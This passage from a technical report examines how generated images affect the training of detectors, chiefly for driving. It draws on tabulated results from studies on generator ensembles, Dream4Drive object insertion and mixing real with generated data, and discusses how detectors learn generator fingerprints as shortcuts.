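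A filter that removes high frequencies would suppress such a peak, but it would also discard fine detail that a driving detector may need to recognise distant pedestrians.

A filter also cannot restore what the generator lost. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) found stronger high frequencies in images that had passed through an autoencoder, while Nebioglu and colleagues found that autoencoders remove sensor noise. Both findings can be true if the decoder adds regular patterns and loses random ones. *Dual Data Alignment* copies high-frequency content from the original photograph into the processed version. This could work for the background of an edited street scene, but a newly generated object has no original to copy from.

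### Several generators with the same number of images

If one generator produces all 5,000 synthetic frames of wheelchair users, they can all carry the same fingerprint, which a detector can learn as a shortcut. If ten generators with different fingerprints supply 500 frames each, the detector has to learn ten patterns to use that shortcut, and each pattern reduces its training error by less. Each generator should supply frames of every class, because if one produces all the cyclists and another all the pedestrians, the fingerprints still reveal the label.

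The best controlled comparisons come from medicine. Larsson, Akbar and Eklund trained the same GAN 20 times on brain scans from 313 patients (*Does an ensemble of GANs lead to better performance*, 2022). They then trained networks to outline tumours, using 100,000 generated images in total regardless of how many GANs supplied them. Training on real data alone gave a Dice score of 0.729, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the true outline on real scans.

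| GANs | Generated images only | Real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.592 | 0.730 |
| 5 | 0.628 | 0.734 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.735 |
| 20 | 0.648 | 0.734 |

Using ten GANs instead of one closed about 40% of the gap with real data, and adding ten more brought no further improvement. When the training set included real data, the number of GANs hardly mattered. Training all 20 took about 100 days on one graphics processor, which is a lot of computation for such a small gain.

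In *Beyond a Single Mode*, Tronchin, Löfstedt and colleagues (2025) used more varied generators. For each of three sets of medical images, they trained 22 kinds of GAN and saved each at five stages of training, which gave 110 generators. Every classifier trained on as many images as the real set contained. The table shows the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes of real test images.

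| Training images | Pneumonia X-rays | Breast ultrasound | COVID-19 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.607 |
| One GAN, average of 110 | 0.652 | 0.407 | 0.339 |
| Best single GAN | 0.854 | 0.707 | 0.588 |
| All 110 GANs | 0.823 | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| Selected group of 30 to 38 GANs | 0.867 | 0.755 | 0.573 |

Mixing all the GANs was much safer than picking one at random, but the best single GAN beat the full mixture on both sets of X-rays. That comparison is biased toward the best GAN, because the researchers picked it using its results on the test images. They chose the selected group without those results, by looking for GANs whose combined output matched the real training images well and whose individual outputs overlapped little. A developer should therefore check each generator before adding it to the mixture.

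Neither experiment measured fingerprints, so the gains may come from more varied content rather than a weaker shortcut. In each experiment, all the GANs learned from the same real images, so none could learn about a disease missing from those images. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the combined images of all 110 GANs had only 12% coverage.

Driving generators trained on the same logs would have the same limitation, and even separately trained copies of a generator can leave some of the same traces in their output. Published driving experiments that compare one generator with several at equal data size are hard to find.

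### Dream4Drive and equal training time

Developers can anchor training in real data by keeping real frames in the training set and also by basing the generated frames on real scenes. Zeng and colleagues did both with Dream4Drive, the object-insertion method used in their Trellis comparison.

They first showed that earlier comparisons had favoured generated data. Developers had commonly trained one detector on generated images and then on real ones, which gave it twice as many training epochs (passes through the data) as the detector trained only on real images. The table shows the results after the real-only detector also trained for twice as long. Tracking accuracy (AMOTA) falls when a tracker misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or confuses one with another. Panacea and SubjectDrive are earlier driving generators.

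| Training data | Epochs | Detection (mAP) | Tracking (AMOTA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Standard | 34.5 | 30.1 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | Standard | 36.1 | 31.2 |
| Real | Double | 38.4 | 34.1 |
| Real and Panacea | Double | 37.1 | 33.7 |
| Real and SubjectDrive | Double | 38.1 | 33.7 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | Double | 38.7 | 34.4 |

SubjectDrive seems to add 3.6 points to detection if the real-only detector gets half the training. With equal training, it is 0.3 points behind.

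Dream4Drive added only 420 generated samples to 28,130 real ones, an increase of 1.5%. Zeng and colleagues inserted one object from each of ten categories into each of seven real scenes, making 70 short videos, and took six frames from each video. The next table gives results at a higher image resolution, with a control in which software simply pasted the same 3D objects into the scenes.

| Epochs | mAP: real | mAP: pasted | mAP: Dream4Drive | AMOTA: real | AMOTA: pasted | AMOTA: Dream4Drive |
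|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 37.9 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 43.5 |

Most of the early gain in detection came from the extra objects, since pasting alone produced 4.0 of the 4.6 points. The gain over real data shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4 as training continued, so part of the early gain may reflect faster learning. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other sets of scenes, mAP changed by at most 0.2 points. The 1.4-point gain is therefore probably real, but the 0.3-point gain at the lower resolution is close to normal variation.

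More insertions did not help. Using 35 scenes instead of seven lowered mAP from 44.5 to 43.6 with triple training. The gains were uneven across classes, with average precision rising from 36.7 to 40.8 for buses but falling from 45.4 to 43.9 for bicycles.

### What the real background keeps

Dream4Drive extracts depth, surface direction and edges from each real frame, then adds a picture of the new object and a mask of its position. A video generator draws the whole frame from these inputs. The street keeps its real geometry, including kerbs, junctions and building positions, so the developer doesn't depend on a generator to invent a plausible road.

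However, the generator replaces the original pixels, so its trace can cover the background as well as the new object. Zeng and colleagues also redrew the nuScenes validation scenes with Dream4Drive. A detector trained on real images scored 36.1 mAP on the real versions and 24.4 on the redrawn ones. The researchers treat the result as evidence of good control over object positions, but the drop of about a third also shows that the redrawn scenes differed considerably from real ones.

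Every generated training frame contains an inserted object, so the generator's trace indicates that an extra object is present, but not where it is. Adding some frames that the generator redrew without inserting an object would weaken that link.

Each inserted object's 3D model starts from one view in a real image, and an image generator invents the hidden sides, which may be wrong. Inserted vehicles always move in a straight line, and the method can't automatically keep them on the road or stop them from passing through pedestrians. Objects placed close to the camera can block others, and they helped less than distant ones (39.7 mAP against 40.5).

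### How much real data helps

Real images still improve accuracy when a model also trains on a large generated set. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 real images per ImageNet category and reached 47.8% accuracy. Adding 2.4 million generated images raised this to 61.0%, but training on 500 real images per category with no generated ones gave 68.0%. Combining the 500 real images per category with the generated set gave 73.1%.

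The ratio of real to generated data in each training batch also matters. Yu and colleagues got the best results when about half of each batch was real, and accuracy began to fall when the generated share reached 70%. When batches were about half real, accuracy kept improving until the generated set was six times as large as the real one. In an earlier study that used a different generator, a classifier trained with too many generated images did worse than one trained on real images alone.

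Nobody has established why a little real data helps so much. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* suggests that real data may correct shortcuts based on artifacts. It cites evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple cues into objects. A small set of real images might be enough to change how a detector combines those cues, without the detector having to relearn edges and textures.

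Developers can also use real data to decide when to stop training. Adamkiewicz and colleagues kept the version of each classifier that did best on held-out images from its own training source, which for most classifiers was a generator. A developer with even a small set of real validation images could use those instead, so that the choice of version doesn't depend on the generator.

The developer should search for existing real images before generating any. Geng and colleagues suggest that generation may be most useful for combinations that are rare or absent in the generator's training data. Generated images of those combinations also need the closest checking.

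### Matching the remedy to the fault

A detector might miss powered wheelchairs because its generator draws only manual ones. The reliable remedy is to record real examples and use them to train the detector or repair the generator. M4World needed real clips of tree-hauling trucks, and the crash study's new model learned from real accident videos. Using several generators might also add powered wheelchairs to the training set, but only if at least one of them learned to draw them. Frequency filters and separate normalisation can't add the missing examples.

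Adding real data doesn't automatically stop a classifier from relying on a generator's fingerprint. If the developer adds 100 real frames of powered wheelchairs to 5,000 generated ones, 98% of the wheelchair frames still carry the fingerprint. A whole-image classifier that relies on it gets those frames right in training, so training does little to reduce that reliance.

The developer could generate street frames without wheelchairs until wheelchairs are equally common in real and generated frames, so that a frame's source no longer helps predict its label. If one real frame in 1,000 contains a wheelchair, this would take about five million generated frames. It is more practical to show the real wheelchair frames more often during training or, as Qraitem and colleagues did, to finish training on real data alone.

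Correcting a misleading link between attributes, such as road workers and bright vests, requires examples that show one without the other. These can be real photographs, or edited ones combined with Nagano and colleagues' penalty. Hiding from the network whether an image is real or generated would not weaken the link, because vests look much the same in both.
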